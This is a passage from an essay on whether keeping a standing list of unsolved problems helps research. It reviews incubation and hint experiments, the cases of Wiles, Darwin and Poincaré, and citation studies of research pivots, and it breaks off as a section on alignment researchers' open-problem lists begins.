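A researcher with a single goal has an N of one, and so needs a higher M or p to get as many matches. To expect 1.2 matches a year, the researcher needs a p of one in 167 with 200 techniques, or one in 17 with 20. Thomas Edison kept M high by seeking out materials to test. In Weitzman's example of the light bulb, he tried thousands before finding a filament that worked.

Someone who follows the literature without a list makes about one trial per paper, on the paper's own task. For these trials p should be much higher, because the reader's skills suit the field. If p is one in 20, two hundred papers a year would yield ten possible improvements. But with nine equally capable rivals reading the same papers, the reader would notice six of the ten, be first with one, and lose the other five to rivals. One success a year is more than the list's 0.72, but beating a recent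 paper is usually worth less than progress on a problem that has stayed unsolved for ten years.

Schulman needed only a few well-chosen techniques for his running robot, and he later developed better versions of them himself. N × M × p includes only techniques that come from elsewhere, so it leaves out the versions he developed.

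## Experiments on unsolved problems and later hints

In the model, each check takes the owner of a list a minute, which adds up to 40 hours a year. The checks would take no time if old problems came to mind on their own whenever something relevant turned up. To test this, psychologists have let people get stuck on puzzles and then shown them a hint without telling them it was a hint. Their experiments also bear on questions Rota left open, such as how long to work on a problem before putting it aside and whether to write the list down.

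### How a chance hint might work

In *Demystification of Cognitive Insight*, Seifert and colleagues (1995) proposed a theory they called opportunistic assimilation. According to the theory, when someone reaches an impasse on a problem, the failure leaves a trace in long-term memory that marks the problem as unfinished. The person turns to other things and later happens to come across the missing idea, perhaps in a lecture on another subject. Taking in the idea activates the trace and brings the old problem back to mind, even though they weren't looking for a connection. They can then try to work out how the idea applies.

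If this is right, someone who keeps a standing list gets many trials from ordinary reading and spends extra time only on the few techniques that remind them of a problem.

Psychologists call time away from an unsolved problem incubation, a term that Graham Wallas popularized in 1926. Poincaré had already described four such periods in his own mathematical work, though without using the word (Gilhooly, 2016). Breaks seem to help. Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, counted 39 experiments since 1938, of which 26 found a benefit, 10 found none, and 3 found one only in certain groups. Sio and Ormerod (2009) also found a positive effect in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, a meta-analysis of 117 studies.

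Breaks could help for several reasons that don't involve hints, so a benefit from breaks is not enough to support opportunistic assimilation. Hamming believed one of the other explanations, that the subconscious keeps working on the problem, but the evidence for it is weak. *The merits of unconscious thought in creativity* (2008) describes an experiment with very difficult word puzzles, in which a short distraction made the answers more accessible in people's minds but produced no more correct answers than an equal period of conscious thought.

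There is better support for the explanation that a solver may be stuck because the same wrong idea keeps coming back, and a break gives them time to forget it. Smith and Blankenship tested this in 1991 by giving some people misleading clues along with their puzzles. Dodds and colleagues report that a five-minute break helped only the people who had seen those clues. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda found that a delay helped more when people returned to a puzzle in a new context that they did not associate with the wrong ideas.

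These explanations lead to different habits for someone who keeps a list. If wrong ideas simply fade, it makes sense to return to each old problem now and then, whatever one has been reading. New techniques matter only if hints also help people solve the problems.

### Eight puzzles in 45 minutes

In *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, Christensen and Schunn (2005) tested the whole sequence from impasse to solution in one sitting. They gave 40 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh a booklet of eight puzzles, one to a page, and 45 minutes to solve them in any order. In one puzzle, the students had to work out how many matches a knockout tennis tournament with 88 players needs.

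To disguise the hints, the experimenters asked each student to play the editor of a puzzle magazine, whose secretary would bring in other puzzles to rate for difficulty. One arrived every five minutes, with its solution on the back. Four were cues, each built on the same idea as a puzzle in the booklet, and four were unrelated distracters. The cue for the tennis puzzle was about 44 Vikings who fight in pairs until only one survives. Every fight kills one man, so there must be 43 fights. Likewise, every tennis match eliminates one player, so the tournament needs 87 matches. Students received a cue only after they had tried and failed to solve the matching puzzle.

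The students eventually solved 53% of the abandoned puzzles that had a cue, compared with 17% of those that had a distracter. They spent almost 40% longer on the distracter puzzles after first leaving them, so extra effort does not explain the difference. Nobody worked without interruptions, so the experiment can't show how much of the 17% came from the break. But a break alone would have helped both kinds of puzzle, so the gap must come from the cues.

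The theory also predicts that a cue will bring the old puzzle back to mind at once. Christensen and Schunn used video recordings to see which page each student turned to after rating a puzzle. After a cue, students turned to the matching page half the time. To find out how often this would have happened anyway, the researchers checked what the same students did after distracters. For about the first 21 minutes, until they had seen every page, students nearly always turned to the next new one. After that, they tended to go back to pages they had not answered. The table shows how often students went straight to the matching puzzle.

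| Stage of the session | Expected from habit | Unaware, averaged by student | Unaware, all cues pooled | Had caught on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing all eight puzzles | 1% | 28% | 24% | 60% |
| After seeing all eight puzzles | 16% | 66% | 46% | 78% |

Christensen and Schunn emphasize the averages by student, but these are probably too high. They assumed that a student understood the purpose of the cues after going straight to a matching puzzle once, so each student can have at most one such return counted as unaware. Someone who returned at the first cue scores 100%, and someone who returned at the second scores 50%. If the true chance of returning were 46% at every cue, averaging by student would give around 60%. The pooled figures are more reliable, and they are still far above what we would expect from habit.

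The rate was lower early in the session, when students who still had new pages to look at seem to have carried on with them even if they had just read the answer to an old puzzle. A researcher in the middle of a project is in a similar position, and may need Hamming's encouragement to drop the project.

Students who had caught on did better at both stages, although the 60% comes from only five cues. Students counted as having caught on if they had already made one connection, so they may have been better at making connections from the start. Still, the simplest reading is that people find more connections when they are looking for them.

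After an irrelevant puzzle, students who had not seen the whole booklet turned to the next new page 96% of the time, so they followed false leads at most 4% of the time. For a student with four old pages to go back to, that is roughly 1% per old puzzle. Spontaneous reminding in this experiment missed more matches than the model's quick check but produced fewer false leads, which is an advantage when each false lead takes a day to pursue.

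Students who missed a connection at first could still make it later. Those who went straight to the matching puzzle solved it 67% of the time. Those who did not still solved it 32% of the time, twice the rate after a distracter. In 17 of the 20 cases where they solved it later, they said they had been aware of the link. Presumably they remembered the cue when they next looked at the puzzle. A researcher can therefore make the connection either when learning a technique or when rereading an old problem, and each rereading is another chance to apply what they have learned since the last one.

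### Word puzzles where hints failed

The evidence looks much worse in experiments with word puzzles, which usually come from the Remote Associates Test. People are given three words and look for a fourth that goes with each. For *apple*, *house* and *family*, the answer is *tree*.

Smith, Sifonis and Tindell (1998), in *Hints Do Not Evoke Solutions Via Passive Spreading Activation*, first confirmed that people recognized a solution word, such as *tree*, 43 milliseconds faster after reading a related hint word, such as *leaves*. They then gave other volunteers ten seconds on each of twelve puzzles and a second chance later. Just before the second chance, the volunteers judged whether a string of letters was an English word. For half of the puzzles, that string was the hint.

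The hints did not help people who did not know about them. In one experiment, they solved 13% of the leftover puzzles after a related word and 12% after an unrelated one. In a larger experiment, the figures were 10% and 13%, so the hints may even have made the puzzles harder. Another group in the larger experiment, who knew that some of the words were hints, solved 16% with a related word and 12% without one. This gain was small, given that the hint appeared seconds before the puzzle.

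Smith, Sifonis and Angello (2012) also found that hints during a break helped only people who knew to expect them, according to Shaw's *Diversity in Mathematical Insight Experiences in the Wild* (2022). Dodds, Smith and Ward (2002) showed some people the actual solutions during the break. Even these helped only when people deliberately used them, according to Seabrook and Dienes's *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect*.

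Shaw replies that these experiments never tested opportunistic assimilation, because they stopped people too soon. The 2012 study allowed ten seconds for each puzzle, and Dodds and colleagues allowed thirty. Someone who stops after ten seconds has not reached an impasse and has no record of failure for a hint to activate. Shaw notes that Moss, Kotovsky and Cagan (2011) chose such a short time so that they could interrupt people before they got stuck.

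Moss and colleagues interrupted people at different points while they worked on word puzzles, then hid solution words in a word-recognition task. People later solved more of their leftover puzzles if the interruption came just as they reached an impasse than if it came earlier or after they had kept working while stuck. A likely reason is that by the impasse they had explored the puzzle but had not yet become too attached to their failed attempts.

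But some kinds of help do not seem to require a long struggle. Seabrook and Dienes gave 60 students at Warwick University fifteen seconds on anagrams such as OKMNEY. Before each of two sessions, the students searched a grid of letters for hidden words, either all animals or all fruit and vegetables. They believed the grids belonged to somebody else's experiment. None of the hidden words was a solution, but many of the solutions were also animals or fruit and vegetables. For these anagrams, splitting the work over two sessions raised the solution rate by an estimated 13 percentage points, after allowing for practice. The other anagrams showed no such benefit. Seabrook and Dienes conclude that a second setting brings different ideas to mind, and that the theory does not need to assume a stored trace of failure.

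A hint can help people who don't notice it. In *Effects of subliminal hints on insight problem solving*, Hattori, Sloman and Orita (2013) showed half of 509 people a one-minute film containing a hint too brief to see consciously. The hint raised the solution rate among those who did not recognize it. In an experiment that Seabrook and Dienes describe, a diagram helped most when it appeared as part of somebody else's problem. When the experimenters presented it as a clue and told people to use it, those people did worse than people who got no hint.

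These results conflict, and nobody has fully explained why. Seabrook and Dienes guess that a single idea, such as a theme or a diagram, can influence a solver without any effort, while separate hints to many problems need attention. A standing list is the second case, so on this view its owner should deliberately check new techniques against the list and not rely on the right problem coming to mind.

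Christensen and Schunn's students connected separate puzzles without help, but their cues were much richer than a single word. They read a complete puzzle, understood its solution and judged its difficulty. This suggests that someone who has followed how a technique solves one problem is more likely to be reminded of another than someone who has only skimmed an abstract for the technique's name.

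### Getting stuck first

In his paragraph, Rota does not say how well people must know each problem on their list. In Christensen and Schunn's experiment, students had spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds on the puzzles they went straight back to after a cue, and 2 minutes 12 seconds on those they did not. The time since they had left the puzzle made no clear difference, averaging 5 minutes 49 seconds and 6 minutes 35 seconds respectively.

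The students chose how long to spend on each puzzle, so the extra time may partly reflect their interest. Silveira's 1971 experiments avoid this problem because she decided when people stopped. Her participants had to work out how to join four chains of three links each into one closed loop for 15 cents, when opening a link costs two cents and closing one costs three. The obvious method costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain completely apart and use its links to join the other three. Dodds and colleagues report that 81% of the people who took a 3.5-hour break after 13 minutes' work solved the puzzle, compared with 38% of those who worked for the same total time without a break. When Silveira combined these results with those of an earlier experiment, a break after only three minutes gave no advantage. Participants received no hints, so work before a break seems to help whichever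 explanation of incubation is correct.

Earlier work on a problem may matter most for techniques from distant fields. *Overcoming Blocks in Conceptual Design* (2008) describes an experiment in which designers received information that was very similar to their problem or only distantly related. Similar information affected their work even if they saw it before they started, but distant information did so only when they saw it during a break, after they had begun. If solutions often come from outside a problem's field, as they did on InnoCentive, someone who keeps a list of problems has the most to gain from distant hints, which require earlier work.

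One older experiment casts some doubt on this. Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about destroying a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Participants read a story about an army that splits up to attack. Those who had tried the puzzle before reading the story did no better than those who tried it only afterwards. But each group had about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Christensen and Schunn recommend repeating the comparison on a larger scale.

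Together, the experiments suggest working on each problem until one is stuck, then stopping. A problem that someone copies from another person's list and never tries to solve is less likely to come to mind when a useful technique comes along. The case for rotating among several problems while still working on them is weaker. Some earlier studies found that people solved more word puzzles this way, but *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving* (2024) did not find the same gain in accuracy, though switching may have made people faster.

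### One puzzle taken home

Another weakness of laboratory hints is that the experimenter chooses them. In ordinary life, people come across thousands of things a day, any of which might help a particular solver. Shaw therefore sent students home with a puzzle they had not solved. It asks for a correct equation that uses the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the signs + and =, each exactly once. Nearly everyone tries addition alone. The solution uses an exponent: 3² = 4 + 5.

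Students first spent six minutes on the puzzle in the laboratory, where a short break made no significant difference to their success. Those who failed were asked to carry on as normal and report online if the answer came to them in the next three days. In the first study, 87 of 166 students solved it, and four of them mentioned a hint, although Shaw had not asked about hints. One was playing a computer game while students nearby talked about squaring both sides of an equation. Another was doing homework for an English class whose themes included "power".

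In the second study, 70 of 147 students solved the puzzle at home, and 90% of those 70 said they had reached an impasse. Shaw asked whether anything around them had helped, and 21 said yes. Shaw reports this as 24% of solvers, but 21 out of 70 is 30%. The 24% may be a slip, since 21 is 24% of 87, the number of solvers in the first study. One student looked up when a tour guide pointed at a building and saw Einstein's equation *E = mc²* on a mural. Another stared at the corner of a desk and thought of Pythagoras' theorem. That student had just been describing the study to a boyfriend on the phone, so the puzzle was already in mind and the desk may have helped little.

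The 30% is hard to interpret because Shaw had no control group. Squares and powers are common on a university campus, and the students who never solved the puzzle may have walked past just as many of them. Shaw's question also gave examples of hints, such as a formula on a whiteboard, which could have led people to search their memory of the day for one. Other solvers may have used hints without noticing them. The reports show that reminders can happen outside the laboratory, days after an impasse, but not how often people encounter a hint and fail to use it. A better test would send half the students an unrelated message containing a squared number and compare how many in each half solved the puzzle.

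### Remembering twelve problems

Shaw's students had one unsolved puzzle, while a reader who follows Rota's advice has twelve. Bluma Zeigarnik found in 1927 that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. But according to Christensen and Schunn, Patalano and Seifert (1994) found that people remembered unsolved problems better than solved ones only when they had reached few impasses. If people fail to solve most problems, an unsolved one does little to stand out.

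This is a possible objection to a list of twelve, and a stronger one to a list of fifty. Shaw makes a related complaint that the word-puzzle experiments often include twenty puzzles at once, which people have difficulty remembering, and cites work by Moss, Kotovsky and Cagan (2007) on how unfinished goals affect the information people take in. But people in those experiments had first seen the puzzles that day. A mathematician who has cared about a problem for ten years will not forget it just because the list has eleven others. The greater danger is that three or four favorites come to mind easily and the rest hardly ever do.

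A written list should help with this. Christensen and Schunn's students effectively had one, a booklet containing all eight puzzles. Recordings showed them turning straight to the right page, so they were not searching the booklet for a match, but they did not have to remember the puzzle's details. Carlini rarely looked at the older entries in his file, so the list has to be short enough to reread, perhaps whenever a technique seems important. None of these experiments compared people with and without a written list, so its benefit is an inference from how participants' memory failed.

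Writing down what a solution would need may also help. In *Predictive Encoding*, Patalano, Seifert and Hammond (1993) asked 128 students to imagine snooping around a friend's room. The students read about several difficulties, such as a ring stuck on a finger and a fallen poster, and some wrote down how they might deal with each one. Later, everyone read about objects in the room, such as a jar of Vaseline, and noted any earlier difficulty that each could solve.

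Objects that students had thought of themselves reminded them of the right difficulty 96% of the time, compared with 74% for objects they had not thought of. The rate was also 74% for students who had made no plans. For other students, reading a plan that the experimenters had written raised the rate only from 77% to 81%. The 96% probably overstates the benefit of thinking of an object slightly, since people tend to think of obvious objects first. Almost anyone would connect a thumbtack with a fallen poster, but connecting a gumball with one requires reasoning that chewed gum is sticky.

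For the domino puzzle, the owner might add a note that she needs a reason why no arrangement could work, not just a search through them all. The cup lecture would then fit her note. Making such a note did not make students worse at recognizing objects they had not planned for, so the owner loses little by guessing wrong. But the note gives no extra help in recognizing techniques that solve the problem in a way nobody imagined, and those techniques may be the most valuable.

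The students in Patalano and colleagues' experiment knew to look for a use for each object, so they were deliberately testing each one. That probably partly explains why even the unexpected objects worked three times in four. Together with the word-puzzle results and the students who caught on, this supports Rota's instruction to test each new trick against the problems. Spontaneous reminders also help, but in the pooled figures more than half of the cues didn't trigger one, even though students had tried the puzzles only minutes before.

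### From minutes to years

None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a research problem stays on a list. Christensen and Schunn found that time away made no difference, but they compared breaks of about six minutes, so their result doesn't show how much of a trace is left after six years. There is reason for concern, because Yaniv, Meyer and Davidson (1995), in a study that Seabrook and Dienes discuss, found that failing to answer a question made people benefit more from later seeing the answer, but only if they saw it soon enough after the failure.

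Longer experiments are hard to interpret. In 1938, Catharine Patrick gave people two to three weeks to propose a scientific study of heredity and environment, and asked them to keep a diary of their ideas. Scientists rated their proposals above those of people who had answered in one session. But Dodds and colleagues point out that the diary-keepers could have worked on the problem the whole time. In a 1964 study by Mednick and colleagues, hints helped people with word puzzles when there was a 24-hour break, but the break itself did not help.

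Hints also came far more often in the experiments than they do in research. Every second puzzle that Christensen and Schunn's secretary delivered contained a hint to a problem in the booklet. If a technique has a one in 2,000 chance of matching any given problem, only about one technique in 167 will match a problem on a list of twelve. Students who noticed that the puzzles contained hints had good reason to keep looking, because they soon found another. A researcher may check every paper for months without finding a match, and it would be natural to stop. The experiments can't show how long people keep up deliberate checks that almost always fail.

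Other differences favor the researcher. Students had a few minutes with a puzzle that meant nothing to them, while a specialist may have spent months on each problem and can recognize it in an unfamiliar form. Christensen and Schunn mention research by Kevin Dunbar, who found that people use analogies much more readily in real settings than in the laboratory. So the return rates of 24% and 46% could be too low for an expert who has recently worked on a problem, and too high for one who has not thought about it in years. Occasionally working on each problem until stuck again would refresh the researcher's memory, and the researcher may have something new to try by then.

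## Cases from history and records of careers

Evidence about waits of years or decades has to come from history. Two famous discoveries seem to fit Rota's description, and both have dated records to check, unlike Hamming's story about fission.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles, a British number theorist, was ten when he found a book about Fermat's Last Theorem in his local library. The theorem states that no nonzero rational numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number of three or more. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof in the seventeenth century, but nobody had found one since. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize (2005), Wiles recalled working on the problem for many hours as a child and again as a student. He put it aside when he started graduate work because the methods he had tried were worn out, which left him without what Hamming called an attack. He explained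 in *Very old problem turns 30*, in Plus, that he had realized a professional shouldn't work on the problem because it probably wouldn't produce any results.

Other mathematicians found the approach to Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles used. In 1984 Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat's equation had a solution, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, and used its numbers to write down an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). A conjecture from the 1950s and 60s held that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular, meaning roughly that it corresponds to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. Frey strongly suspected that his curve would not be modular, and Kenneth Ribet proved this in July 1986 by way of a conjecture of Jean-Pierre Serre. A solution to Fermat's equation would therefore contradict the modularity conjecture. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it was enough to prove the modularity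 conjecture for "semistable" curves, the class to which Frey's belongs (citation for Wiles's Abel Prize, 2016).

Wiles heard about Ribet's proof at the end of that summer. He told NOVA he knew at once that the course of his life was changing, because "my childhood dream was now a respectable thing to work on."

This hit came very quickly, but it required none of the alertness that Rota recommends. Frey and Ribet had already connected the technique with the problem, and the friend mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem along with Ribet's name, so any number theorist who heard the news could see what it meant. Most mathematicians thought the modularity conjecture was completely inaccessible, but Wiles had carried Fermat's problem since childhood, which gave him a reason to act on the news when others did not. He had studied elliptic curves at Cambridge and modular forms at Harvard, so he was as well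 placed as anyone to try the conjecture before 1986, but he had been pursuing a generalization of his Harvard work. In his research statement for the National Academy of Sciences' *Andrew J. Wiles*, he wrote that Fermat's Last Theorem motivated his work on modular forms from 1986 on.

Andrew Wiles did the opposite of keeping twelve problems and worked on one, Fermat's Last Theorem, for seven years. He worked mostly in private, since he soon found it inadvisable to discuss the problem. After five years he reduced it to a question of exactly the type he had studied at Harvard and in his early years at Princeton. *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994) reports that he announced the proof on June 23, 1993, at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge. His colleague Nick Katz then pointed out a problem that led Wiles to discover an error. Wiles found a way around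 it in September 1994, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

That makes eight years from hit to proof, or about 1,900 working days. In the earlier model of a standing list, a hit took 120 days to develop. Someone whose hits all took as long as this one could follow up four or five in a career and would never get to most of a list of twelve. Wiles's seven years fit Hamming's advice to concentrate on one important problem, but it's hard to see how having eleven other problems on a list would have helped him after 1986.

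Wiles was also lucky that the new result fell in his own specialty. The Abel Prize (2016) biography calls this "an amazing twist of fate". Fermat's Last Theorem had been famous for centuries, and many other people must have kept it in mind in the same way without ever getting a result they could use.

### Darwin and Malthus

Charles Darwin was looking for a mechanism that could change one species into another. He recalled in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* that in October 1838, fifteen months after he had begun his systematic inquiry, he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population "for amusement". Malthus argued that human numbers can quickly outgrow the food supply, so competition for food and space constantly holds them back. Darwin wrote that it struck him at once that favorable variations would tend to survive such a struggle and unfavorable ones would not. This would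 result in new species, so he now had "a theory by which to work".

Darwin wrote this in 1876, nearly forty years later, so it needs checking against the notebooks he kept at the time. For a while the notebooks seemed to contradict him. *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species* (De Beer, 1960) concluded from Darwin's list of books that he had not read Malthus before October 3, 1838, the day after he finished his third notebook on species. If so, nothing in that notebook could have come from Malthus. But the notebook was missing pages. *Charles Darwin's Notebooks, 1836-1844* (1987) explains that Darwin cut some out in December 1856 to file them by topic. The missing pages were published in 1967. According to Herbert, in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, they establish when Darwin was reading Malthus and record his immediate response.

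The entry, which Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* reproduces, shows that Darwin misremembered the date by only a few days and was right about how quickly he had applied Malthus. On September 28 he was already applying Malthus to animals. He wrote that hawks, cold and other causes must on average kill the same number of each species from year to year, so a decrease in even one species of hawk would instantly affect all the rest. He compared the pressure to a hundred thousand wedges, forcing adapted structures into the gaps in nature or making gaps by pushing out weaker ones. He thought the purpose of this wedging must be to sort out the proper structures and adapt them to changes.

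In this entry he doesn't mention variation among individuals of one species, the part that supposedly struck him at once. He seems to have made the connection in a day and worked out the theory more gradually, then merged the two in memory. Other people's accounts of hits may well have the same fault. The moment of connection is vivid and easy to date, and people credit it with thinking that took longer.

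Darwin's case also differs from Rota's picture in two ways. First, Darwin was actively working on the problem rather than leaving it dormant. He had been filling notebooks with it for more than a year and, as he said himself, was well prepared to appreciate the struggle for existence. Second, the technique was forty years old. Malthus had first published the essay in 1798, and thousands of people had read it. A technique therefore only has to be new to the list's owner, and an old book from another subject may be worth as many trials as this month's journals.

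The American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* describes Darwin as always reading widely, on the lookout for new ideas, so his reading of Malthus "for amusement" may have been less accidental than the phrase suggests. In this respect he resembles the students in Christensen and Schunn's study who had realized they were being given hints.

Hamming would have wanted Darwin to drop everything and pursue the idea of natural selection. Darwin was so anxious to avoid prejudice that he decided not to write even the briefest sketch of it for some time. He wrote one in 1842 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, twenty-one years after reading Malthus. In the meantime Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same theory independently, and Darwin avoided being second only because their work was presented jointly in 1858. The delay gave him time to collect evidence, which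 made the book better, but he would have lost priority to a quicker rival.

### Poincaré on the step of the omnibus

Poincaré's best-known insight resembles these cases, except that no outside result prompted it. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he described spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function, which he later called Fuchsian, could not exist. After black coffee kept him awake one night, he established that some did. He then left on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines does not hold.

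Poincaré already knew both halves of this connection. He remembered that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared the way for it, but Project Gutenberg's *L'œuvre de Henri Poincaré*, a French account of his work, suggests that his study of non-Euclidean geometry led him to the problem. If so, he had rediscovered a link between two things he was working on at the same time. The idea incubated for days and did not come from anything he read or heard.

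Poincaré's next insight was more like trying a technique on an unsolved problem. He had made little progress on some questions in arithmetic and didn't suspect that they were connected with Fuchsian functions. Disgusted, he went to the seaside for a few days. While walking on the bluff, he realized that the transformations of certain quadratic forms were also identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. An idea from one problem fit another on which he was stuck. Since the idea was his own, the case supports Rota's remark that good mathematicians reuse a few tricks, but it provides little evidence about testing other people's.

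Poincaré did not drop everything when an idea came to him. When one came on an omnibus, he continued his conversation and verified the idea after returning home. The solution to a later difficulty came to him in the street during his military service, and he left it until the service was over. These delays apparently did no harm, since he mentions no pressure from rivals and he felt sure he was right. He warned, though, that a false idea sometimes feels just as certain, especially one that comes in bed while half asleep. That is another reason to recheck an apparent solution before setting other work aside for it.

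### How far a hit takes you from your own work

These three cases have the same survivorship bias as Hamming's account, but publication databases also include the papers that nobody noticed. Several groups have used these databases to study what happens to researchers who change direction.

The largest of these studies is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analyzed about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020, along with patents. They measured the size of each paper's pivot by comparing the journals it cites with those the same author had cited in the previous three years, on a scale from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for a completely different one. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field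 and had grown over the five decades. It also appeared when outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, had pushed or drawn researchers into new areas, so it probably isn't explained only by weaker researchers moving more.

On average, large pivots lead to a highly cited paper 2.2% of the time, less than a third of the rate for staying put. But that average includes pivots people made because a grant ran out or a topic became fashionable, so it may not apply to a researcher who drops everything for a hit in an unfamiliar area. Suppose one large pivot in ten follows a real hit, and 10% of those lead to a highly cited paper. The other nine in ten would then need a success rate of only about 1.3% to produce the 2.2% average, and pivoting on a hit would be better than staying put. The one-in-ten and 10% figures are invented, but the published averages don't rule them out, because a database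 doesn't record why researchers moved.

It is also unclear whether work on a long-held problem should count as a pivot. Hill and colleagues' measure depends on what the author has recently cited. Wiles changed his goal completely in 1986 but kept using elliptic curves and modular forms, so he would probably have scored low. Someone who had thought about a problem in another field for ten years without publishing on it would score high when they wrote it up. So would someone who solved a problem in their own field with a method from a distant one, because the paper would cite journals new to the author.

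These are different risks for the owner of a list. The first person may know the problem well but lack a reputation and contacts in its field, while the second has both but may misunderstand the method. The penalty could come mainly from either, or from people who know neither the problem nor the method. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version, praised the data but questioned the use of journals in place of fields. It added that the benefits of pivoting remained under-explored, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result.

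*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps separate some of these explanations by looking at applicants to doctoral programs, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Those changing discipline still faced a penalty in admissions. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to have exceptional success with publications or citations, so a student can't count on such success to make up for the risk. Someone whose new technique seems to fit a problem in another field would do well to find a collaborator there before starting.

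Outsiders did have an advantage in the InnoCentive contests, but there firms wrote out the problem and tested the answers, so outsiders didn't have to know which questions mattered or persuade anyone to read their solutions. A paper's citations depend on both. An outsider may therefore have a better chance with a problem that has a clear test of success, such as a mathematical conjecture, than with one where specialists must first agree that the result is interesting.

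### Several topics at once

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied smaller moves, between topics within physics. They took 3,420 authors with at least 50 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. For each author, they linked any two papers that shared a reference and counted each dense cluster as a topic. They left out clusters of one or two papers and found that physicists most often had about four topics in a career. Half of the physicists had over 70% of their papers in their three largest topics.

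Four topics is far fewer than twelve, and the number hardly changed over the twentieth century. Physicists switched between topics more often as the century went on, because they increasingly worked on several at once. If any of them kept a dozen problems in mind, most of those problems never led to a series of papers.

Productive physicists commonly return to old topics, however. Zeng and colleagues built a model in which an author starts each new paper either from the last one or from a random earlier one. The model best matched the real careers when authors started from a random earlier paper about 60% of the time. It includes only returns to topics the author has already published on.

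During about the first twelve years of their careers, the most productive tenth of physicists switched topics less than average, but later they switched more. Those with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and colleagues advise funders to help young scientists stay on their topics, which agrees with Schulman's warning about switching too often. But they also suggest that people may switch early because their topic is uninteresting or too difficult, in which case switching would be a result of their problems rather than the cause.

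Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that successful scientists are less likely to change topics afterwards, which makes frequent switchers look worse than they are. When they allowed for this, the negative relation between switching and citations in their data disappeared. They, too, used the American Physical Society's journals, with 25,245 authors of at least ten papers each, and repeated the analysis for chemistry and biomedicine.

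Yang and colleagues also measured how often researchers changed areas separately from how far they moved. Frequency is the share of a researcher's papers that enter an area absent from their previous five papers. Distance depends on how rarely the topics of the new paper and the earlier ones occur together in the literature. Researchers who moved often but not far had the best future results, with up to 19% more citations per paper. Those who changed drastically to this pattern also improved significantly. Yang and colleagues think these researchers probably changed on purpose, but can't prove it.

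If this holds up, a hit on a problem close to one's current work is a fairly safe reason to switch, even for someone who has switched recently. It also suggests listing problems from neighboring areas, which conflicts a little with the earlier warning against near-identical problems. A reasonable compromise is to vary the problems within reach of one's own field and take techniques from anywhere. Staying close seems to help in biomedicine too. According to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, when the same researcher becomes more specialized by one standard deviation, the impact of their papers rises by 25.7%. The benefit shrinks over a career, so an older researcher gives up less by following a hit into new territory.

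### Exploring before focusing

Wiles and the great scientists Hamming described had many interests before they concentrated on one. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) tested whether this order matters. A hot streak is a period in which someone's work has much more impact than usual for them. Liu and colleagues used ten-year citation counts to find the hot streaks of 20,040 scientists, then measured how evenly each scientist's papers were spread across topics before and during the streak. They did the same for artists, using auction prices, and for film directors, using audience ratings.

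In all three groups, people worked on more varied things than usual before a hot streak and became more focused once it began. The chemist John Fenn studied a wide range of subjects before he concentrated on electrospray ionization, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them. This work won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2002. When scientists shifted from exploring to focusing, the chance that a hot streak was starting was 19.2% above the baseline. The chance was below the baseline when they explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first.

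This is the best support in the publication data for dropping everything, if the researcher has explored other topics first and then stays with the new one. It does not support jumping from hit to hit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is modest. If the baseline chance of a hot streak starting in a given year were 5%, the shift would raise it to about 6%. The causation could also run the other way, since a scientist may concentrate on a new line of work because it is already going well.

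The topic scientists focused on during a hot streak was less likely to be the one they had explored most recently, their most cited one, or their most popular one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh several possibilities before choosing. The same pattern would appear if people returned to an older problem when something new made it tractable, but the study cannot distinguish the two explanations.

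All these databases record a topic only after someone has published on it, so they would miss Wiles's childhood attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem and Darwin's notebooks. A physicist with twelve private problems looks the same as a colleague with none until one of the problems leads to a paper. If none ever does, the record shows only a specialist who stayed in one field. The minimum paper counts exclude other relevant people. A mathematician who spends seven years on a single proof will have trouble reaching fifty papers, and a young researcher who abandons all other work to follow a false lead may leave science before reaching ten.

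## How alignment researchers keep and use lists of open problems

Alignment researchers often publish their lists of open problems, whereas the problems a physicist thinks about in private don't show up in publication databases. Some lists help people choose a project. Some record what one researcher thinks matters most. Others collect objections that any proposal for making AI safe would have to overcome.

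### Menus for choosing a project

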